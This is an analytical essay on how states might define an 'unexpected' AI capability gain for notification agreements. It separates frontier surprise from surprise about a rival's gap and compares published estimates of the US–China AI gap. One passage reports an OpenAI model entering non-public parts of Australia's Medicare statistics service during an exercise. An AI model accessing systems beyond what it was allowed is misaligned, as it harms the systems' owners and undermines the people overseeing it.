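# When Is an AI Capability Gain Unexpected? The Worldwide Frontier and a State's Expectations of Its Rivals

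## Why states might have to warn each other of unexpected AI gains

An AI capability gain is unexpected when some interested party did not foresee it. A government in regular contact with the company that trains a model may already know what the model can do by the day of its release, while a rival government is only then finding out. A gain can also surprise a rival without advancing the worldwide frontier. DeepSeek's models in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, all of them Chinese, alarmed the United States mainly because Americans had thought their makers were further behind. So if two states promise to tell each other about unexpected gains, they also need to agree on whose expectations count.

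### Capability gains and duties to notify

A capability is something a model can do under stated conditions, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or completing a programming task of a given length. A capability gain is the difference between what a system can do now and what systems could do before. It may come from training a better model or from giving an old model new tools, more computing time for each answer, or many copies of itself to work with, so it does not always come with a new product name. Frontier models are the most capable in the world at a given time, and the frontier is the level they have reached, overall or in one domain such as cyber operations.

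In spring 2026, Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, exposed major security weaknesses in software, and banks and other companies made urgent repairs. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, foresaw similar "step function" gains in models from Google and OpenAI, and that the US government was consulting all three companies. Another such gain would hardly have been unexpected to Bessent, but an official in Beijing had no such consultations to draw on.

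A notification duty requires one state to inform others promptly when a defined event occurs. Its trigger is the event that requires notice, its deadline is how soon the notice must be sent, its content is what the notice must contain, and its recipient is the state or office that gets it. In what follows, the notifying state is the state where the gain occurs, which must give notice, and the receiving state is the one it must tell.

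States already have duties to warn each other of nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, which typically happen at a particular place and time. A capability gain is harder to date. Developers find out what a model can do by testing it, sometimes over weeks and sometimes only after release, so it is unclear when the notification period should begin. The first people to know are also usually company employees rather than officials, so a duty between governments is of little use unless the notifying state has some way to learn of the gain.

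### Warning of danger and preventing misreading

States have two different reasons to want notices about AI. They may want warning of a danger so that they can protect themselves, or they may want to keep a rival from misreading an event and reacting to something that did not happen. According to a proposal in Lawfare, an AI hotline could serve both purposes by helping to prevent unintended escalation and protecting against accidents and emergent effects from civilian frontier models.

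A warning of danger can differ greatly from a message meant to prevent misreading. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Suppose the model had entered a Chinese ministry's server instead. The warning would give the ministry's engineers technical details, such as which security hole to close and whether the model might still be active. The message would assure the Chinese leadership that no American agency had ordered the intrusion. One telephone call could convey both, but the engineers could act on the technical details even if they did not believe the assurance.

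Surprise matters more when the purpose of a warning is to prevent misreading than when it is to protect against a dangerous model. A model that can break into banks is dangerous whether or not anybody foresaw it, although people who did not foresee it will have prepared less. Misreading depends mostly on what the receiving state already believes. A state that knows a rival's laboratory has reached a certain level needs no explanation when the laboratory releases a model at that level, but a state that thought the laboratory was a year behind may suspect theft, a secret military programme, or the loss of a lead on which its own plans depend. These suspicions can arise without any accident or injury.

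### The US–China incident channel

One current arrangement, between the United States and China, comes close to covering such warnings, though it began with the danger from third parties. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Lawder reported, the two delegations discussed guardrails for AI, and Bessent announced a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. He added that there would probably be no such discussions if China were leading the race. The leaders discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. By 21 July, Reuters was reporting a planned dialogue, according to Asia Times (2026).

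The US proposed a notification system on 20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the system would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security, and that Bessent did not explain how it would work. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and that a day later Beijing had not said whether it would accept.

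Agreement followed within the week, during Xi Jinping's state visit of 23 to 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight items. The two countries establish a China-U.S. AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November 2026, and agree to set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the White House wording beside the Chinese. The two are almost the same, except that the White House text has "super intelligence", or SI, wherever the Chinese text has AI. President Trump prefers this name for the technology in general, so it does not confine the channel to systems that surpass human beings. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum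 on crisis communication. An AI event that looks military might therefore fall under either arrangement, and the published texts do not specify which.

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the channel's purpose on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reports that he said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from emerging risks and prevent misunderstandings between them, and that he spoke of direct channels for either side to warn the other promptly of a serious AI incident. The American account therefore includes both purposes of notice. Bessent also expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. The Chinese summary mentions only risks and benefits.

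It is still unclear what counts as a serious incident. On the morning after the summit, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that nobody could tell which incidents would justify using the channel or what kinds of notice each side would give. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, EconoTimes found that public materials still did not define a reportable incident, name any staff or set out steps to take after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for notice, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Of the four parts of a notification duty, the channel so far has a recipient in outline and, in Bessent's talk of prompt warning, the beginnings of a deadline. It lacks a trigger and content, at least in public. Neither government appears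 to have published an outcome of the November talks by early December.

The record of the two countries' older crisis lines gives some reason to care about these omissions. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 Hainan Island air collision. Calls on the defence telephone link require 48 hours' notice, and the people on these lines lack the expertise to judge how significant an AI incident is. A defined trigger would not make either country answer a call, but it would make silence harder to excuse. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University whom Lim and Kok interviewed, is more hopeful. Sun argues that the two sides can set up a notification mechanism without first building strategic trust, as long as they admit that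 they share vulnerabilities. Sun wants agreed contact points and a classification of incidents, so that both sides can establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

### Criteria for escalating an incident

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public attempt at such a classification. It draws on European and Californian AI law and on incident reporting in fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety, and arranges eight criteria in a flowchart. The flowchart has three possible outcomes: escalation to an international response, an alert to other countries, or "discarding", which means no action.

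| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did an AI system help to cause the incident? | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Does the system belong to an excluded field, such as defence? | The framework has no exclusions, so the incident goes forward |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has a dangerous model's set of weights (the numbers needed to run it) leaked without confirmed containment? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to stop or correct a system? | Any yes: escalate, without waiting for harm |
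| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with others in roughly the past 30 to 90 days? | If so, add up the harm and judge the cluster as one |
| 5. Harm | Has harm in a recognised category reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | If so, escalate |
| 6. Spread | Does containing the incident or responding to its spread require other countries? | If so, escalate; some milder cases get an alert |
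| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent harm in one country have consequences in others? | If so, escalate |
| 8. Near miss | Did severe harm almost occur, through a failure that systems elsewhere may share? | If so, alert; if not, discard |

None of the eight criteria depends on surprise. Most concern harm, its spread or its permanence. The immediate triggers in criterion 3 apply before any harm has occurred because, as Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, there is little time to intervene and no single actor can see the whole path from event to injury. But even these triggers are types of incident, and they apply when a model has given the help or its weights have escaped, regardless of what anyone had expected of the model.

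An appendix to the full preprint lists "novelty / unprecedented nature of incident" among the criteria that Gomez and colleagues considered and rejected. They knew that the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks include the question of whether an event is unusual or unexpected. But they argue that an unprecedented incident does not call for international coordination if it does no harm and has no plausible way of spreading. They also judged novelty impractical to assess with the information available at the start of an incident. In their view, other criteria already capture whatever matters about novelty. An incident without known predecessors will show up as unmatched under criterion 4, and a new kind of failure may point to weak controls under criterion 8.

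Suppose a model turns out to be far better at breaking into networks than any foreign government had expected, but nobody has yet misused it. Strictly, it would never enter the flowchart, because it has caused no incident. If an assessor included it anyway, it would meet none of the immediate triggers, and there would be no harm to add up, grade or contain under criteria 4 to 7. It would also fail criterion 8, which requires a closely averted incident, so the result would be discard. This is an inference from the flowchart. Gomez and colleagues tested ten documented incidents, including a cyber-espionage campaign, an exposed database and an alleged ricin plot, but none was only an advance in capability. Five ended in escalation, two in an alert and three in discard.

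Leaving novelty out is defensible if the criteria are meant to decide when countries must act together against harm. It is less convincing if they are meant to prevent misreading, because even a harmless event can cause alarm. The same appendix rejects the actor's intent as a criterion, because intent is rarely clear at the outset and the need for containment does not depend on it. Yet a government deciding whether it is under attack wants to know about intent before almost anything else. The eight criteria suit warnings of danger, but a channel that used them alone would serve only half of what Bessent described.

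Two of the paper's other findings bear on any attempt to fill the gap. Gomez and colleagues warn that thresholds written in legal language without measurable terms are hard to apply under time pressure. "Unexpected" would be especially hard to apply, since no test can establish it until the parties agree on whose expectations count and how to find out what they were. They also point out that developers are usually the ones able to see a hazard before it does harm, but have the least institutional incentive to report it. This is probably even more true of a commercial advance, which a company has good reason to keep quiet until launch.

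A duty to report gains also faces a political objection. Godek and Elmgren argue from precedent in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue on shared risks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and each side benefits. A reporting duty would make the scope much wider. Each government would have to disclose its companies' progress to its main competitor, while American agencies are accusing Chinese firms of copying American models and Bessent calls keeping the US lead a matter "of utmost importance".

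No agreement now in force appears to require states to notify each other of an unexpected gain in AI capability. The US–China channel is for incidents, and the two governments have not published a threshold even for those. Because there is no existing clause to interpret, the drafters of a new one would have to decide whose surprise should count.

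## Two ways a capability gain can be unexpected

A capability gain is surprising only relative to someone's expectations. Expectations differ from one government to the next, so a drafter needs a definition that specifies whose expectations count. Ordinary usage hides this because people call a model surprising much as they call it large, as if surprise were a property of the model. The novelty criterion that Gomez and colleagues rejected also leaves out the observer, since it depends on precedent, which is the same for everyone.

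### Surprise and the observer's forecast

An event surprises an observer to the extent that it differs from the observer's forecast, even if the observer never wrote that forecast down. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compared 18 mathematical definitions from brain research and found that all of them depend on the observer's beliefs as well as on the event. Its opening example is a person who expects a sunny morning, opens the curtains and finds snow. A neighbour with a better weather forecast would not be surprised by the same snow. An article in War on the Rocks defines military surprise similarly, by how far events differ from the victim's expectations.

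The same result can exceed one observer's expectations and fall short of another's. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, commentators predicted its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported three guesses: 156 to 157 from scaling01, 157 to 158 from another commentator, Teortaxes, and 158 to 159 from scaling01's online community. Epoch AI later put the score at 157.3, which was slightly better than scaling01 had expected, slightly worse than the community had expected, and in line with Teortaxes's guess. The score's margin of error, from 154.7 to 159.7, covers all three guesses, so the differences are too small to mean much.

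The National Research Council's *Responding to Capability Surprise* (2013), written for the US Navy, defines surprise by lack of preparation rather than by forecasts. It counts as a surprise any event or capability that could affect a mission and "for which preparations are not in place". This includes weapons that naval forces had known about for years but had not adequately prepared for, which would not be surprises under the forecast definition.

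Each definition suits one of the two purposes of notice. The definition based on lack of preparation is the better guide for a warning of danger. The forecast definition suits gains that might be misread, because misreading depends on what a state already believed about its rival. "Unexpected" has the forecast sense below.

### Records that surprise nobody

A model exceeds the state of the art if it scores higher than the best previous model. Anyone who trusts the measurements can check this by comparing the two scores, whatever they expected. But a record score may not exceed what a particular observer expected, because that observer may have predicted it.

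In AI they have had good reason to. Epoch AI lists 13 models with step-by-step reasoning that topped its index when released, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 (136.6 points) to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 (162.5). A new record came every seven or eight weeks on average. The scores follow a straight line rising 14 points a year, and all 13 fall inside the band that, by Epoch AI's method, has a 90% chance of containing the next record. This is a generous test, because Epoch AI fitted the band to those same 13 models.

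A stricter test is to fit the line to the early records only. A line through the six records up to GPT-5 in August 2025, using the scores Epoch AI had calculated by September 2026, also rises about 14 points a year. Extended ten months to the day of Fable 5's release, it reaches 162.0, half a point below the model's actual score. Fable 5 beat every earlier model on the index, but someone could have predicted its score by extending the earlier trend in a straight line.

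A straight-line forecast would have failed earlier. Models without step-by-step reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. An observer who extended that rate from September 2024 would have put the frontier about 8 points too low a year later. The error built up over several models, so no single release need have shocked this observer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models, so even with hindsight it is hard to say exactly when the frontier became unexpected.

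A gain can also be unexpected without coming near the record, if the observer has misjudged how far behind the record a particular developer is.

### Separating the frontier from the gap

Three quantities are enough to distinguish these errors. Let X be the level of an actor's (a company's or country's) best model on some capability scale. Let F be the frontier, the highest level anyone has reached. Let G be the actor's gap, how far its best model is below the frontier. Then X = F − G.

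Now take an observer who made a forecast before the actor's latest release. Write E[F] for the frontier the observer expected, meaning the average of the levels the observer thought possible, weighted by their probabilities. Write E[G] for the expected gap and E[X] for the expected level of the actor. Since E[X] = E[F] − E[G], subtraction gives

X − E[X] = (F − E[F]) − (G − E[G])

The left side is how far the actor's model exceeds the observer's expectation. On the right, F − E[F] is the frontier surprise, which is how far the frontier exceeds the forecast. G − E[G] is the error about the gap. It is subtracted because a smaller gap than expected puts the actor higher than expected. Its contribution, E[G] − G, is the rival surprise, which is positive when the observer thought the actor was further behind than it is.

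G is zero when the actor's model holds the record. It can be negative if F comes from a trend line or only from other developers' models, because a leader can then be above F. Months work as well as points for measuring the gap if the frontier moves at a known rate. A gap in months usually means what scaling01 calls the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the frontier was where the actor is now. Forecasting how long the actor will need to reach today's frontier is a separate and harder task.

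The equation is true by definition, but it is useful because the two forecasts rest on different evidence, so an observer can be good at one and bad at the other. Forecasting the frontier requires the worldwide record of progress, while forecasting the gap requires information about one actor's people, computing power and methods, some of which that actor may be hiding.

Defence analysts made a similar distinction before the current AI race. The National Academies' *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter*, a 2009 symposium report, found no standard definition of technology surprise and adopted a four-part one from its sponsor in US defence intelligence. Type 1, a major breakthrough in science or engineering, is close to frontier surprise. Type 2, the revelation of another party's secret progress, and Type 3, development by some party at an unexpected speed, are closer to rival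 surprise. A later National Academies committee adopted the same definition. The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) has a single heading for a "new or newly acquired technological capability", which covers both capabilities nobody had before and those one actor has just obtained. Unlike these lists, the equation lets both kinds of surprise occur in one event and shows how much each contributed.

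The first artificial satellite is a clear historical case of rival surprise. *Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise* (John and Stein, 2010) recounts that both superpowers had announced satellite launches for the International Geophysical Year, which ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Sputnik went up in October 1957, so the frontier moved on schedule. The Americans were ready for a Soviet satellite but had assumed that their own would be first, so they expected a positive gap between the American launch and the Soviet one. The gap was minus four months. The same study observes that the mere existence of a new technology rarely surprises nations or their armed forces. More often, they are surprised when somebody uses a known technology in a new way or finishes an anticipated one sooner than expected.

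### A worked example

Suppose the frontier rises 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for reasoning models, or about 1.17 points a month. An official expects a rival's best model to be 8 months behind the frontier, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) of 2 months. The rival then releases a model only 3 months behind, and the frontier is exactly where the official forecast it. The gaps and the standard deviation are invented for illustration.

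The official expected a gap of 9.3 points (8 months at 1.17 points each), but the actual gap is 3.5 points. The frontier is where the official expected it to be (F − E[F] = 0), so the rival's model is 5.8 points above expectation. All 5.8 points come from the gap term, which means the official has had a rival surprise without a frontier surprise.

The official was wrong by 5 months, or 2.5 standard deviations. If the official's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the forecast implied a probability of about 0.006, or 1 in 160, for a gap of 3 months or less. A difference in points does not show how improbable the official thought this outcome was.

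Surprisal turns such a probability into a more readable number. If p is the probability that the forecast gave to an outcome at least as extreme as the actual one, the surprisal is s = −log₂(p) bits. The definition includes more extreme outcomes because the gap is continuous, so the probability of any one exact value is zero. In *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science*, Rafi and Greenland (2019) explain that s bits are as surprising as s heads in a row from a fair coin. They propose surprisal for the results of statistical tests, but the arithmetic is the same for a forecast. The official's surprisal is about 7.3 bits, slightly more than that of seven heads in a row.

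Suppose a specialist who follows the rival's laboratories closely sees the same release, having expected a gap of 4.5 months with a standard deviation of 1.5. The table also includes a more cautious official, who expected 8 months with a standard deviation of 4.

| Observer | Expected gap | Standard deviation | Error in points | Error in standard deviations | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
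| Official | 8 months | 2 months | 5.8 | 2.5 | 0.006 | 7.3 bits |
| Cautious official | 8 months | 4 months | 5.8 | 1.25 | 0.11 | 3.2 bits |
| Specialist | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 1.75 | 1 | 0.16 | 2.7 bits |

For the specialist, the result was about as unlikely as two or three heads in a row. The cautious official's forecast missed by as many points as the other official's, but its surprisal was less than half as large because the cautious official claimed to know less. Surprisal therefore depends on an observer's confidence as well as their central guess, and a government that overestimates the accuracy of its intelligence will be surprised more often than one that recognizes the limits of what it knows.

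All three calculations take the frontier as known. Suppose the first official was also unsure of the frontier, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is roughly what Epoch AI's 90% prediction band for July 2026 implies (the band is about 8 points wide). If the two errors are unrelated, the standard deviation for the rival's level is about 3.4 points. A score 5.8 points higher than expected is then only 1.7 standard deviations above what the official expected, or about 4.5 bits. The official would find the rival's score mildly surprising, but would be much more surprised by how close the rival is to the leaders.

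Surprisal is narrower than ordinary surprise. Rovetta (2026), in *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, distinguishes it from both the psychological reaction and any change of belief. Spectators may be amazed when a footballer with a poor reputation scores with an overhead kick, and still think the player is poor. Similarly, the official could attribute the release to luck and still expect an 8-month gap. If the official revises the expected gap to 3 months, the next release with a 3-month gap will have hardly any surprisal, even though its score is higher.

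There is also no number of bits at which an event becomes surprising in general. Rovetta argues that any cut-off depends on how bad the possible mistakes are. In Rovetta's example of a metal detector, missing a gun is far worse than searching a harmless traveller, so weak evidence is enough for a search. Drafters who wanted a numerical trigger would likewise have to weigh missed notices against needless ones, a judgement they could not make from statistics alone.

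### Four combinations

Either term can be near zero or large, which gives four combinations. In the table below, an observer expects the frontier to be at 160 points and a rival to be at 151, 9 points behind. The numbers are again invented.

| Surprise | Case | Frontier | Gap | Rival's level | Points above expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Every laboratory improves at its usual pace | 160 | 9 | 151 | 0 |
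| Frontier only | Somebody publishes a better training method and all laboratories adopt it at once | 166 | 9 | 157 | 6 |
| Rival only | The rival makes up most of its gap while the leaders stay on trend | 160 | 3 | 157 | 6 |
| Both | The rival makes a breakthrough and takes the record | 166 | 0 | 166 | 15 |

The rival reaches 157 both when the whole field jumps and when it catches up alone. An observer who sees only the rival's score cannot tell these cases apart, though they call for different reactions. A jump by the whole field gives the world new abilities but leaves the order of the competitors unchanged. When the rival catches up alone, its model is no more capable overall than a leader's already was, but one more competitor now has that level of capability. A government has more reason to care about the first event if it is worried about dangerous models, and about the second if it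 is counting on its lead.

When the rival takes the record, the split between frontier surprise and rival surprise depends on whether F includes the rival's own model. If it does, as in the table, the 15 points divide into 6 of frontier surprise and 9 of rival surprise. If F covers only everybody else's models, the frontier is still at 160, the rival's gap is −6, and all 15 points are rival surprise. Both calculations are correct, so two governments that had agreed to report only frontier surprises could disagree about whether this gain qualified, unless they had also agreed beforehand on which models F includes.

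### Hard cases

The two errors can cancel. Suppose an American laboratory jumps to 166 while the Chinese rival is at 151, the level the observer forecast for it. The frontier surprise is 6 points, but the gap is now 15 points instead of the forecast 9, so the rival surprise is −6 and the sum is zero. Somebody who watches only the rival's level will not notice that both parts of the forecast were wrong. The errors cancel whenever the leader moves and the rival stays on its own schedule, because the gap then changes by exactly as much as the frontier.

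The reverse is more likely to mislead. If the frontier stalls at 155 and the rival reaches 151 on schedule, the gap is 4 points instead of the expected 9. Commentators could truthfully report that the rival is less than half as far behind as expected, even though it has done what the observer predicted. Epoch AI's data for the summer of 2026 show a smaller example. No model released between 9 June and mid-August beat Claude Fable 5's score, which left the frontier about 2 points below the trend line. A rival that kept to its own trend would therefore appear to have caught up by nearly two months. An observer should check whether the rival's level was above forecast before calling a narrow gap a rival surprise.

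A cheaper way to reach an existing level of capability is harder to fit into the equation. The US Department of Defense's *Terms of Reference* (2008) for John and Stein's study pointed out that adversaries can achieve capability surprise without leading-edge science, sometimes at a much lower cost than the United States. Suppose a rival reaches the level its observers expected, when they expected it, but for a small fraction of the expected cost. X, F and G all match the forecast, so the equation gives zero, but the observers are still astonished by the cost, which the equation leaves out.

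The remedy is to forecast cost separately. Costs normally fall, and *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates that the computing needed to reach an already achieved level shrinks about 60-fold a year, or 44-fold when some data points are left out. Suppose a level first required $100 million of computing. An observer who assumes a tenfold yearly fall expects a latecomer to spend $10 million one year later. At the 60-fold rate, the latecomer needs only about $1.7 million, which would not surprise an observer who had forecast that rate.

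An observer who misjudges the resources a rival needs can later misjudge the gap as well. Suppose the observer expected the rival to stay 8 months behind because it lacked chips, and the rival turns out to need far fewer of them. The observer no longer has that reason to expect an 8-month gap, so the next forecast of G should be lower, even though the last one was correct.

A company can also surprise its own government. The same equation applies, since the actor in it may be anyone, although "rival surprise" is an awkward name for an error about a domestic firm. If officials believe a laboratory in their own country is a year behind the leaders and it then matches them, they have misjudged G just as a foreign government might. The National Research Council has a similar category, "self-inflicted" surprises, which includes blind spots in a navy's own systems.

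Foreign observers may not believe that such ignorance is possible. John and Stein write that after the United States publicly gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, visible activity stopped as promised. The Soviets assumed that the work had become secret, perhaps because of a breakthrough, and increased their own. A government that truthfully tells a rival it was also surprised by a capability gain may still sound as if it is hiding a programme.

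## The worldwide frontier as a baseline

A claim that a government was surprised is hard to verify because outsiders cannot easily check what it expected. If two states agree on a number for the worldwide frontier and on how fast it normally rises, they can judge whether a new model is more capable than that trend predicts without asking what any official believed beforehand. Several groups publish such numbers, but their estimates of the gap between China and the United States range from a few weeks to most of a year.

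### From test scores to one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Epoch AI observes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get almost everything right and the test can no longer be used to distinguish them. No single benchmark therefore covers the whole period from GPT-4 in 2023 to the models of 2026. Epoch AI-links the benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. If the same models score 90% on one test and 40% on another, the difference shows how much harder the second test is, so a newer model tested only on the harder one can still be placed on the same scale.

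The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for comparing students who answer exam questions of varying difficulty. As scaling01 explains, the index assumes that three numbers determine a model's score on a benchmark:

expected score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A steep slope means a little extra capability raises the score a lot. A program estimates all three by searching for the values that together best reproduce all the observed scores.

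The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, uses a simpler version. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave each model i a capability θᵢ and each individual task j a difficulty δⱼ, with no slope, so that the probability of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). It gave equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Epoch AI does not fix the weight of each domain, and it excludes many cyber benchmarks from its general index. Weakness in cyber therefore lowers a model's score more on CAISI's scale than on Epoch AI's.

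Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty changes neither equation, so the zero point of each scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When it launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly doubling the length of task a model could complete. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point gain roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 13 times higher. If DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

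The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the ECI is like IQ, in that the distance between two scores depends on modelling assumptions. A step from 130 to 140 need not be the same gain in ability as a step from 150 to 160. This matters less for a gap measured in months, which depends mainly on which older model the new one matches. It is a serious problem for trend lines, because a frontier that looks straight on one scale could bend on another.

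### From points to months

New models arrive in jumps, so a lagging model's score has rarely been exactly equal to an earlier frontier score. An analyst who wants to measure the gap in months therefore needs a rule for cases without an exact match. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, has 149.2 points in the scores that Epoch AI had calculated by September 2026, and four reasonable rules give four different gaps for it.

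| Rule | American reference point | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Last record the model has beaten | o3-pro (147.5), 10 June 2025 | 10.4 months |
| Date at which the trend line reached the model's score | 17 July 2025 | 9.2 months |
| First record above the model | GPT-5 (150.0), 7 August 2025 | 8.5 months |
| First record more than one point above the model | GPT-5 Pro (150.3), 7 October 2025 | 6.5 months |

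Epoch AI used the last of these rules when it compared the two countries. The rule treats scores within one point of each other as equal, which is sensible given the margins of error, but it means a small difference in score can change the result a lot. GPT-5 Pro scored 1.05 points above DeepSeek's model. If it had scored a tenth of a point less, the two would have tied, the next American record would have been Gemini 3 Pro in November, and the gap would have been 5.2 months.

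The scores also change, because Epoch AI refits its entire statistical model whenever new results arrive. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 144.6 around the beginning of 2026 to 146.5 by September, although nobody had changed DeepSeek-V3.2 itself. At the frontier's usual 14 points a year, that revision equals about seven weeks of progress. Two states that relied on the index would have to agree on which edition to use.

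### Published estimates of the gap

Besides Epoch AI and CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap, though only for cyber, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Stanford University's AI Index and the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence give their estimates as percentages. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) summarises the AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate.

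| Estimate by | Period or date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American model, ECI | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed model, ECI | 4 months on average |
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | Top Chinese and top American model, leaderboard points | 2.7% |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five domains | About 8 months |
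| AISI | July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Best Chinese and best American model, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | Top Chinese and top American models | About 3% |

The 14-month gap at the top of Epoch AI's range dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, then 14 months old. The average gap of four months for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is also nearly a comparison of the two countries, since almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But Epoch AI used a lenient rule to calculate that average. It refitted the index many times on random resamplings of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least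 5% of the refits. Requiring a strictly higher score lengthens the gap to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, or about seven months of frontier progress. The fall from seven months to four is therefore partly due to the change of rule, as well as to Chinese progress.

The choice of benchmarks can matter more than the rule. DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro level with American models that were then two months old, while CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a 2024 mathematics contest, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing any results, so deliberate selection is unlikely to explain the difference. It is more likely that developers tune their models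 to public benchmarks, and Epoch AI cites evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If they do, measurements that rely mostly on public tests understate the gap.

AISI compared open and closed models without a common scale. It ran each open model on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated network attacks, looked for a closed model with similar results, and counted the months between their releases. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. On the simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released about seven months earlier. In 2025, the same comparison had given a lag of 6 to 10 months.

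Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell from 15% earlier in the year to 9% in May and 3% in October. In late November, however, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output) could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. This is a forecast, so it could come true even if the October figure was right.

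### Why the lead changes hands on one list and never on another

Since GPT-4's release in March 2023, all 18 models that have held the record on Epoch AI's index have come from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Stanford researchers found that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top several times since early 2025, but they used a different measure, so both findings can be correct.

In Stanford's figures for March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 1,503, some 40 points more than the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0. These scores appear to be ratings from an arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of 40 points means winning about 56% of the votes. One good release is enough to overturn a lead that small. Voters also mostly judge answers to the requests they happen to make, and many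 of those requests are too easy to show which of two strong models is better. Epoch AI's method requires scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out arena ratings, and it gives more credit for success on hard tests. scaling01 noted that in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above every American model in an arena for web design, while its score on Epoch's index (ECI) was four to five months behind the frontier.

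The percentages are even less informative than the ranking. Arena ratings have no natural zero either. If the website added 1,000 points to every model's rating, its predictions would stay the same, but the American lead would shrink from 2.7% to 1.6%. The 8-point gap between open and closed models on Epoch AI's index would be about 5%, which sounds like near parity even though it corresponds to several months of work at the frontier. China Daily does not explain what Bloomberg Intelligence's figure is a percentage of.

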